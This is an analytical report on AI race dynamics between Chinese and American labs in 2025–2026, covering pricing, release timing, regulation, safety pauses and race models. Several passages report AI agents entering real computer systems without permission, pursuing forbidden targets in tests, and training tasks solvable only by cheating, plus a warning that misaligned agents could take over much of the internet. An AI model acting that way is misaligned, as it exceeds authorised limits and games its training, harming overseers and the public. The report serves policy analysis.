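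Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that since early 2025 the start-up 01.AI has moved from consumer services to building workflows for companies, mainly with DeepSeek's models. 01.AI may have changed course because it couldn't match the quality of those models, rather than because of the price war.

Competition from outside hosts also keeps revenue from open-weight models low. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* cites Epoch AI's estimates for September 2026, which put the annual AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies at $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 September, eight companies offered Z.ai's GLM-5 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and some charged less than Z.ai did. Over one 24-hour period, outside hosts handled 75% of GLM-5's traffic there.

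In a recording that circulated in China in 2026, Liang seems to tell investors that China had "a bit too many" companies building models. He apparently said he expected modest profits and thought three or four companies would end up in real competition. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates the recording but notes that Liang hasn't confirmed it. The remarks are consistent with what he said in 2024.

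### Holiday launches

Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year and nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba claimed the model beat both DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's sudden fame is the most likely reason for the date, since few companies would choose to launch a product for developers when most of the country is off work. But Alibaba must have started building the model before R1 came out.

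*DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025) reports that some analysts called that week's Chinese releases "coordinated psyops". Coordination could explain why so many came out together, but so could rivalry and a shared holiday.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all launched models before the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, while the industry waited for DeepSeek's next one, according to Digital Watch's *China boosts AI leadership with major model launches*. ByteDance unveiled its video generator Seedance 2.0 on 12 February. The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI rivals intensify competition as DeepSeek prepares new model launch* discussed these releases alongside DeepSeek's preparations for V4. But DeepSeek didn't preview V4 until late April, so if the other labs were hurrying to release first, they did so by about ten weeks.

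Companies also competed for users in China with giveaways, including bubble tea, according to *China’s AI labs unleash new models and bubble tea* (2026). ByteDance had the most to defend, since its chatbot Doubao was China's most popular AI app, with 155 million weekly users. The article also reports a foreign motive for the model launches. Experts thought Chinese labs wanted to attract developers who were frustrated by usage limits and tighter controls at Anthropic and OpenAI.

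### Beijing's warning and the local subsidies

In August 2025 China's state planning agency warned against disorderly competition in AI, as part of a wider campaign against what officials call "involution", competition so intense that hardly anyone profits. According to Fortune (2025), the government seemed to want a more measured approach without slowing overall progress.

Prices still kept falling. In September 2026 Alibaba charged 1 yuan per million input tokens for Qwen3.8-Flash, the same price that had started the war in 2024, for a much stronger model. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 Flash outperformed its predecessor at a tenth of the cost. Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc* quotes the analyst Lionel Sim as saying that every new generation of models in China set a new price floor.

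Customers may buy a weak model if it is cheap enough, or an expensive one if it is good enough. Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* describes a "death zone" in between, where a model costs more than DeepSeek's without being better. A lab in this zone has to cut its prices or quickly build something stronger, so a price war can turn into a race to release new models.

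Local governments were subsidizing competition while Beijing warned against too much of it. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for registering a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, offered 50 million yuan for large foundation models.

Investors may have pushed labs in the same direction. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's shares fell by nearly 4% in a day when it announced GLM-5.3 that August, and that Lea said the company was on "a completely unsustainable commercial footing". A listed company that loses money has a reason to keep announcing good news, but we know of no case where either company changed a release date for its shareholders.

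### Sixteen models in a month

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 new models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026. The total includes image and speech generators but excludes products built on another company's model, according to UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*. NDTV compared it with at least 10 to 12 launches by major American labs in the same month, naming five of them. The American count is looser because it includes updates and variants.

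The Chinese companies launched an average of 1.6 models each, while the five American labs each launched two or more. China's larger total therefore seems to come from having more companies rather than from faster releases by each one.

September's total also overstates how many language models Chinese companies usually release in a month. The comparison site BenchLM, also cited by UDN, counted 20 from eight Chinese companies between July and September, or about seven a month. It had counted 17 in the second quarter and only two in the first. The first-quarter figure looks too low, since Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot all had new language models by the February holiday. Much of the jump between the first and second quarters may be due to incomplete counting, and the rise since then is small.

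Qian found that registrations of new models surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1, which is better evidence that Chinese labs respond to each other. Because the government takes two to five months to register a model, companies would have finished these models one to four months after R1's release. Qian thinks developers were rushing to compete with DeepSeek, which is plausible, though the rising local rewards gave them another reason to register.

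### What the state checks before release

Since 2023, companies in China have had to register generative AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. A company must finish its model before submitting it, so a new entrant then has to wait two to five months to release it. Unlike American labs, Chinese labs all face the same rule of this kind, so none can gain an advantage over the others by skipping the checks.

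For an established lab, though, the rule has little effect on later launches. The registry lists families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. Regulators meant part of the system to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers had refiled. The registry also excludes non-public research, services abroad and models that companies use only internally. A lab could therefore build a model with dangerous cyber abilities and use it in-house without registering it.

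The checks deal mostly with what chatbots tell the public. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under the 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, companies carried out their own safety assessments and submitted the results when they registered.

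According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, the newer standard requires a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and to refuse at least 95% of 300 questions it should not answer. A lab could run such a test in a day. A model could pass it and still be very good at helping a skilled person write a cyberattack.

The 2024 rules also told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, but this requirement is much harder to enforce than a pass mark. China is stricter than the West on some other points. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits China's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting with giving Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability on some measures.

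Chinese officials have begun to pay more attention to catastrophic risks. In February 2026 CAICT, a state-backed research academy, extended its safety benchmark to cover them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But CAICT invites companies to sign up for its assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains, so a lab that wants to move quickly can presumably decline.

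### Tests for dangerous abilities

Much of the available evidence on dangerous abilities in Chinese models comes from outside the companies that make them. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published its own tests for frontier risks in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. Some Chinese companies had signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, but none had fulfilled them by then, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek also didn't join the second round of similar domestic commitments.

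Concordia AI also compares models from 15 leading developers worldwide. In its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for their safeguards, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Neither Google's models nor those of any Chinese developer did so. The scores measure how models behaved in Concordia's tests and don't show what their developers had tested before release.

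Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, and vetted security partners evaluated the model before the company released the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

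A lab loses much less by delaying a model's weights than by delaying the whole model. If Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 through its own service during those two weeks, no outside host could undercut it, as some later did with GLM-5. The delay may even have made Z.ai money. The testing is no less useful for that, but the episode is weak evidence of whether Z.ai would accept a loss for safety while its Chinese rivals kept launching.

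### How soon after training

ChinaTalk says there is evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out. The most striking example is Xiaomi, better known for its phones and cars. Colville's *AI Safety & Xi Jinping Thought* recounts that the company livestreamed part of the training of MiMo-V2.6 on 17 September 2026, and that by 22 September the model topped Artificial Analysis' ranking of open-weight models.

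Báo Mới dates the livestream to 22 September. Whichever date is right, Xiaomi had at most five days between that stage of training and the launch. Its staff could have tested earlier checkpoints, as OpenAI did, but Xiaomi was releasing open weights, which it couldn't withdraw afterward.

Chinese labs also compete directly for staff. At the end of 2025, Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli from DeepSeek, where she had worked on some of the ideas behind R1, to lead its model team.

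One example can't show what is normal. OpenAI testers told reporters how many days they were given to test. We have no similar accounts from China, so we can't say how long testing windows there were originally or whether competition has shortened them.

### The American standard

ChatGPT started a rush to build chatbots in China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes commentators in China asking why the breakthrough had happened elsewhere, five years after their government published a comprehensive AI plan. Chinese labs have compared themselves with American ones ever since. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best international ones to get the same results, and he wanted to close that gap.

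He said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. American export controls may therefore affect the pace of Chinese labs more than any American model launch does. The controls slow training but also encourage labs to find cheaper designs like the one behind V2. In September 2026 iFlytek and China Telecom released models trained on Chinese chips, which serves Beijing's goal of technological self-reliance as well as the companies' own needs.

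National prestige may also affect when labs release models. China's leaders responded to R1 with new confidence, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). In January 2025 the government invited Liang to a symposium to give his views on policy, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports.

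The timing resembles that of GPT-4o's launch, but nobody has said publicly why Moonshot chose 16 July. If Moonshot chose the date because of the conference, it was following a Chinese political calendar rather than an American lab's schedule.

People at DeepSeek mostly name American companies when they talk about rivals. Liang said in 2024 that OpenAI was "not a god" and wouldn't necessarily stay ahead. Asked about competition from ByteDance, he said, "we don't really care". According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, in 2026 a DeepSeek engineer rejected calls for a slowdown because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

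The actions of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors suggest that they put domestic rivals ahead of American ones. ByteDance cut prices nine days after DeepSeek released V2, and Alibaba launched a model nine days after DeepSeek released R1. No Chinese lab has as clearly changed a price or launch date within days of an American release since Baidu announced Ernie Bot the day after Google announced Bard.

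This is nearly the reverse of the American pattern, in which OpenAI's founders named Google as their rival in private and Altman named China to officials. But for Chinese labs we have little beyond public statements, mostly from one unusually research-minded company. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that he is chasing OpenAI may be telling his staff to watch Alibaba, and we have no internal emails to check this against because no lawsuit has forced the labs to publish them.

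## The pauses and delays of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training while Z.ai was holding back the weights of GLM-5.3. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work and shelved a planned release, and Meta said it had delayed a model. Their competitors kept releasing models throughout, so having close rivals does not make it impossible for a lab to slow down.

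The labs blamed the pauses and delays mostly on their own accidents. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into real computer systems without permission.

### What each lab stopped

On 18 August, OpenAI announced its first pause, a two-week stop to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. The company paused because of the accidents and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber abilities.

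OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. In a test modelled on the July accident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, and some of the work that improved Astra's behaviour began long before the pause.

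On 14 August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and had paused the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning for several weeks. By then, the outside tests and most of that training had resumed.

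Anthropic's pause had therefore probably begun before 14 August. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic paused particular training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on) and not whole models. But OpenAI announced its own pause when its closest rival appeared to be continuing as normal.

Anthropic had also slowed down in the spring, before any of the accidents became public. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented the move of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of the response to the summer's accidents, but Anthropic dates most of that effort to April. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and for about a month nobody could change the environments used in reinforcement learning. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as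 tasks that a model could only solve by cheating.

OpenAI led Epoch AI's index in April, when Anthropic slowed down, and Anthropic led it in August, when OpenAI paused. If only the leader could risk waiting, we'd expect the opposite. Public scores may exaggerate how far behind Anthropic was in April, though, because it had already developed a stronger model, Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's second pause followed another breach of its restrictions, during a training run on 20 September. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead tied the decision to incidents earlier in the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

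| Lab | What it held back | How long | American releases at the time | Chinese releases at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an experimental DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6 | GLM-5.3, V4 Flash |
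| OpenAI | Work with tools on its most capable models | From late September, with no end date | Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved by 28 September | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | MiMo-V2.6 |

Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. This delay is harder to classify because the account is Zuckerberg's own and the dates are too vague to match with any lab's releases, though Anthropic and OpenAI both launched flagship models in the first three days of September.

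The government also caused at least one delay. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). A competitor cannot exploit a delay for long if the government soon restricts its models too.

### Why a lab could stop without its rivals

None of the pauses was a complete stop. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its pause. Two weeks is also less than a third of the seven-week gap that had recently separated OpenAI and Anthropic. We can't tell from such short pauses whether either company would accept a six-month delay.

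Competition may even have pushed OpenAI towards caution. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the speed of its testing in 2025. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Researchers who leave one American lab can easily join another, so a lab can fall behind domestic rivals by being reckless as well as by being slow.

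Dario Amodei says Anthropic uses this pressure deliberately. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious reason to believe this, but the mechanism is plausible, and it works much better between labs that hire from the same pool than between an American lab and a Chinese one.

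Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. This could push them to move faster, since investors like a company in the lead, or to be more cautious, since a serious accident just before the sale would be very expensive. Freedman expected the length of the pauses to depend on market pressures and on how hard it was for labs to check that their models were behaving as intended. Altman stressed the second factor, writing in a post quoted by SmarterX, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress."

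### The letter and Amodei's essay

By mid-August, more than 1,100 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists objections to the statement, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

The August pauses partly support that objection. But a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own risks and bears the commercial cost itself. This is why Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which it says is needed to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics".

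On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made the fullest case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and OpenAI's accident in July had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could attempt. He worried that such a group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Earlier calls for a pause had made little sense to him because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

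He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
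3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Evaluators can reveal that a lab has broken a promise to slow down, but they don't slow the lab down themselves. Amodei left the part that would slow Anthropic down for the second step, which requires its rivals to take part.

He writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that every company should act as if OpenAI's accident had been its own, but he doesn't single out a commercial rival as the obstacle. He prefers regulation of all American frontier labs to a voluntary deal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his reason, which is that a law also covers "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". His worry there is about American companies, since an American regulator couldn't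 bind anyone else.

### How far the lead over China allows a slowdown

China limits the second step. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei fears China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

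On Epoch AI's September scores, American labs led Chinese labs by about four and a half months. If the American labs worked at half speed and the Chinese labs didn't slow at all, the lead would last nine months, and the Americans would gain four and a half months of extra time. A gentler slowdown could last longer but would gain no more time. Yet Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

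He has two ways to close that gap. One is to lengthen the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants to make it "as large as possible" by restricting chip sales, chip smuggling and distillation. The other is the third step, an agreement with China.

A third possibility is that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. If their pace fell by a quarter while the American pace halved, the same lead would last 18 months, and the slowdown would gain nine months. *America First*, an essay published after Moonshot released Kimi K3, argues that American labs might therefore be able to coordinate and still keep their lead, but says this is speculation.

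Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of Amodei's case vague. A country could lead in cyber defence and trail in robotics, and drones need minerals and factories as well as good models. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that people may lose control of AI and then assuming that a Chinese system would obey Beijing. A larger American lead might also give Beijing more reason to act, perhaps against Taiwan, before that lead became permanent.

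Amodei could answer the objection about control, since he says Chinese projects would run the same risks of misalignment that American companies are trying to prevent. His worry about drones applies if the Chinese projects happen to avoid those risks. The objection about what counts as a lead is harder to answer. If labs may slow down only by the size of their lead, somebody has to measure it, and estimates used in 2026 ranged from about three months to more than six.

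### Support and opposition

Other American labs responded within a day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to give outside evaluators the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this commits him to no particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's own delay of its Muse model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already opposed slowing down.

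President Trump refused, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought his instinct was right. Trump's position is coherent if the lead is small and falling behind would be a disaster. It is also close to Amodei's, since both want to keep China from catching up and disagree mainly about whether the United States can give up any of its lead.

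But Trump was less consistent about protecting the lead over China. NDTV notes that he was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and had held back from harsher measures against smuggling. His administration had a reason to be cautious, because Beijing can restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons need. Still, Amodei was asking for more protection of the lead than Trump was, even though Trump cited the lead as a reason not to slow down.

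Other critics thought Anthropic was acting in its own interest. David Sacks had accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. The American Conservative makes a similar argument about a cartel: only rich companies can afford heavy regulation, so new ones would struggle to enter, and open-source models, perhaps the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic, might suffer most.

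The magazine also questions how independent the evaluators would be. It says that METR, which Amodei suggested, takes no money from AI companies but gets some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

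Karpf (2026), writing from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger and blames companies racing for market share and investors' money. He doubts that the company winning that race should decide how to slow it down, since Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown then might well have suited Anthropic. That doesn't explain why OpenAI and xAI, which were behind, agreed so quickly, unless they thought no binding rule would follow.

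Chinese critics described the proposal as an attempt to protect American dominance. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it a plan "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The criticism is partly fair, because the essay asks for tighter limits on China's access to chips. That request also makes the third step harder, since Beijing has little reason to join a slowdown whose proponents want China to stay behind.

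### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

A company may stop its own training at any time, but an agreement among competitors to stop together could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could treat a deal on pacing as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers would wait longer for better models, and each lab could charge high prices for its current one without worrying that a rival would soon replace it.

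The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law meant to encourage joint research, gives labs some antitrust protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial and suggests that companies involve the government. In March 2026, Nicholas Felstead argued in the Lawfare article *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already had the tools to reassure labs that wanted to work together on safety. By June, after Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, he was warning in a second Lawfare article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent it.

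Sharing a method for catching dangerous behaviour is much easier to defend in court than agreeing on how fast to train, because it can improve every company's product rather than deliberately delaying them all. Even a lab that expected to win might prefer to avoid years of litigation.

A law that applied to all the labs would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey a law aren't making a private agreement. The labs could also ask for an exemption from antitrust law, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request "a ruse".

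The request for permission to coordinate with other American companies suggests that domestic competition matters, either because a lab fears losing ground to those companies or because it hopes to earn more by competing with them less. A lab that felt held back only by China would have no use for that permission.

### From the White House Accord to December

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord brought the main domestic rivals into one agreement, but it is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company trains or releases models.

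A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could keep an accident from turning into a crisis between the two governments, but it doesn't require either country's labs to wait.

By November Amodei had moved on to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He concedes that Anthropic speeds up the field by being ahead, but thinks a leader has more power to pull other labs towards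 good practice.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the argument he finds in Dario Amodei's essay that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's objection to a pause is about China. Amodei's two other reasons for continuing to develop AI, its benefits and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely, don't depend on a rival.

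The one commitment that a competitor had matched, working with embedded evaluators, was already weaker than it sounded. Anthropic had begun doing this by November, but Mowshowitz reports that the labs weren't giving evaluators the full access of an employee because they had trade secrets to protect. Companies keep such secrets mainly from competitors, so rivalry had limited even the step that didn't require anyone to slow down.

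The August pauses had largely ended by 1 September. OpenAI made ending its September pause conditional on new safeguards. We know of no announcement that it has fully resumed work, and of no rival that paused to match it.

### Which rival stood in the way

OpenAI named no rival, American or Chinese, when it explained its August pause or the restart. In the debate over a wider slowdown, people did cite competitors, but which ones depended on who would slow down. Anthropic pointed to a race to the bottom across the field when discussing one company slowing down alone. Amodei and Trump both pointed to China when discussing a slowdown by all American labs. Amodei cited it as a limit on how long the labs could wait, while Trump cited it as a reason not to slow down at all.

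A lab that pauses alone first loses ground to its closest rival, and OpenAI and Anthropic were each other's closest rivals. Competition from China matters more as more labs join the slowdown. A lab can therefore honestly call China the main obstacle to a national slowdown even if it has never changed a launch date because of a Chinese model.

Labs that paused faced rival releases from both countries, but the most threatening ones were American. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and within a week the press was reporting that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In December 2025, OpenAI had apparently brought GPT-5.2 forward after a similar launch by Google. This time, it didn't trust its new model to stay within its limits, and its recent accidents had drawn the attention of reporters and the government. OpenAI might have found it harder to wait if the model had only needed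 more testing.

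## Would US labs slow down if the foreign competitor were gone?

Amodei and Trump disagreed about pacing, but both treated China as the limit on how far American labs could slow down. If every Chinese lab stopped work tomorrow and the American labs carried on, that limit would disappear.

Without Chinese rivals, each American lab might lose less by waiting. Politicians could also no longer oppose safety rules on the grounds that China would pull ahead, and labs could no longer cite China as a reason not to agree on a slower pace.

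Past releases provide a rough test of the direct effect. Google rushed to release Bard when no Chinese lab had a chatbot like ChatGPT. OpenAI apparently hurried GPT-4o out to beat Google in May 2024, when the Chinese lag measured by Epoch AI was at its peak of 14 months. If American labs slowed down whenever China fell behind, they should have been in the least hurry that spring. But labs might behave differently with no foreign rival than with a distant one, and executives may already have been worrying about where China would be by 2030. Since nobody can remove the foreign competitor and see what happens, we have to rely partly on theory.

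### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

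A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves, and both have chosen the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth *s*, the probability that its AI would succeed, so the team gains *s* points. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and a win is now one point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses half a point on average. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

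With three teams, each has only a one in three chance of winning, so it has less to lose from its own recklessness, and safety falls to a third. For *n* teams, *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The calculation changes if everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team then always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

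| Teams | Capabilities unknown, *e* = 1 | Capabilities unknown, *e* = 0.5 | Capabilities known, *e* = 1 | Capabilities known, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 80% | 61% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% | 67% |

If we treat China as the fourth team, removing it lowers the risk only from 75% to 67%, or from 80% to 75% if capabilities are known. But if China was also the rival everyone most feared losing to, and the remaining teams feel half as much enmity without it, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, or from 80% to 53% if capabilities are known. The model uses one level of enmity for all teams, so this is only a rough picture of a race in which American labs fear losing to a Chinese lab more than to each other. Still, it suggests that much depends on how much worse an American lab thinks it would be to lose to a Chinese lab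 than to another American one.

A lab that fears a Chinese dictatorship might think it much worse than losing to an American rival. But American labs don't always trust each other. OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship under DeepMind's chief executive, and Musk sued Altman.

When labs know each other's capabilities, only the second-place lab affects the leader's safety level. Suppose one American lab has a capability of 0.9, another has 0.8 and a Chinese lab has 0.6, with *e* equal to 1. The leader's safety level is 0.1. Removing the Chinese lab leaves that level unchanged, whereas removing the second American lab raises it to 0.3. Because labs publish benchmark scores, this version is probably closer to reality than the one in which nobody knows any lab's capability.

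An extra team can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model describes a single race with a permanent winner, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real labs, so the percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and aren't forecasts.

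### A race among American labs only

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models competition between AI labs without any foreign rivals. He focuses on what he calls the takeoff period, between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main case, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule limiting their research would extend it to 69 months.

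Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, which adds some danger.

Competing labs go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. First, getting ahead raises a lab's chance of winning commercial leadership. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one in three if all are level. Second, a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

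Gan compares the two cases by asking how much safer an extra month must make things before a lab will accept the delay. He measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole takeoff. For competing labs, the minimum reduction is:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

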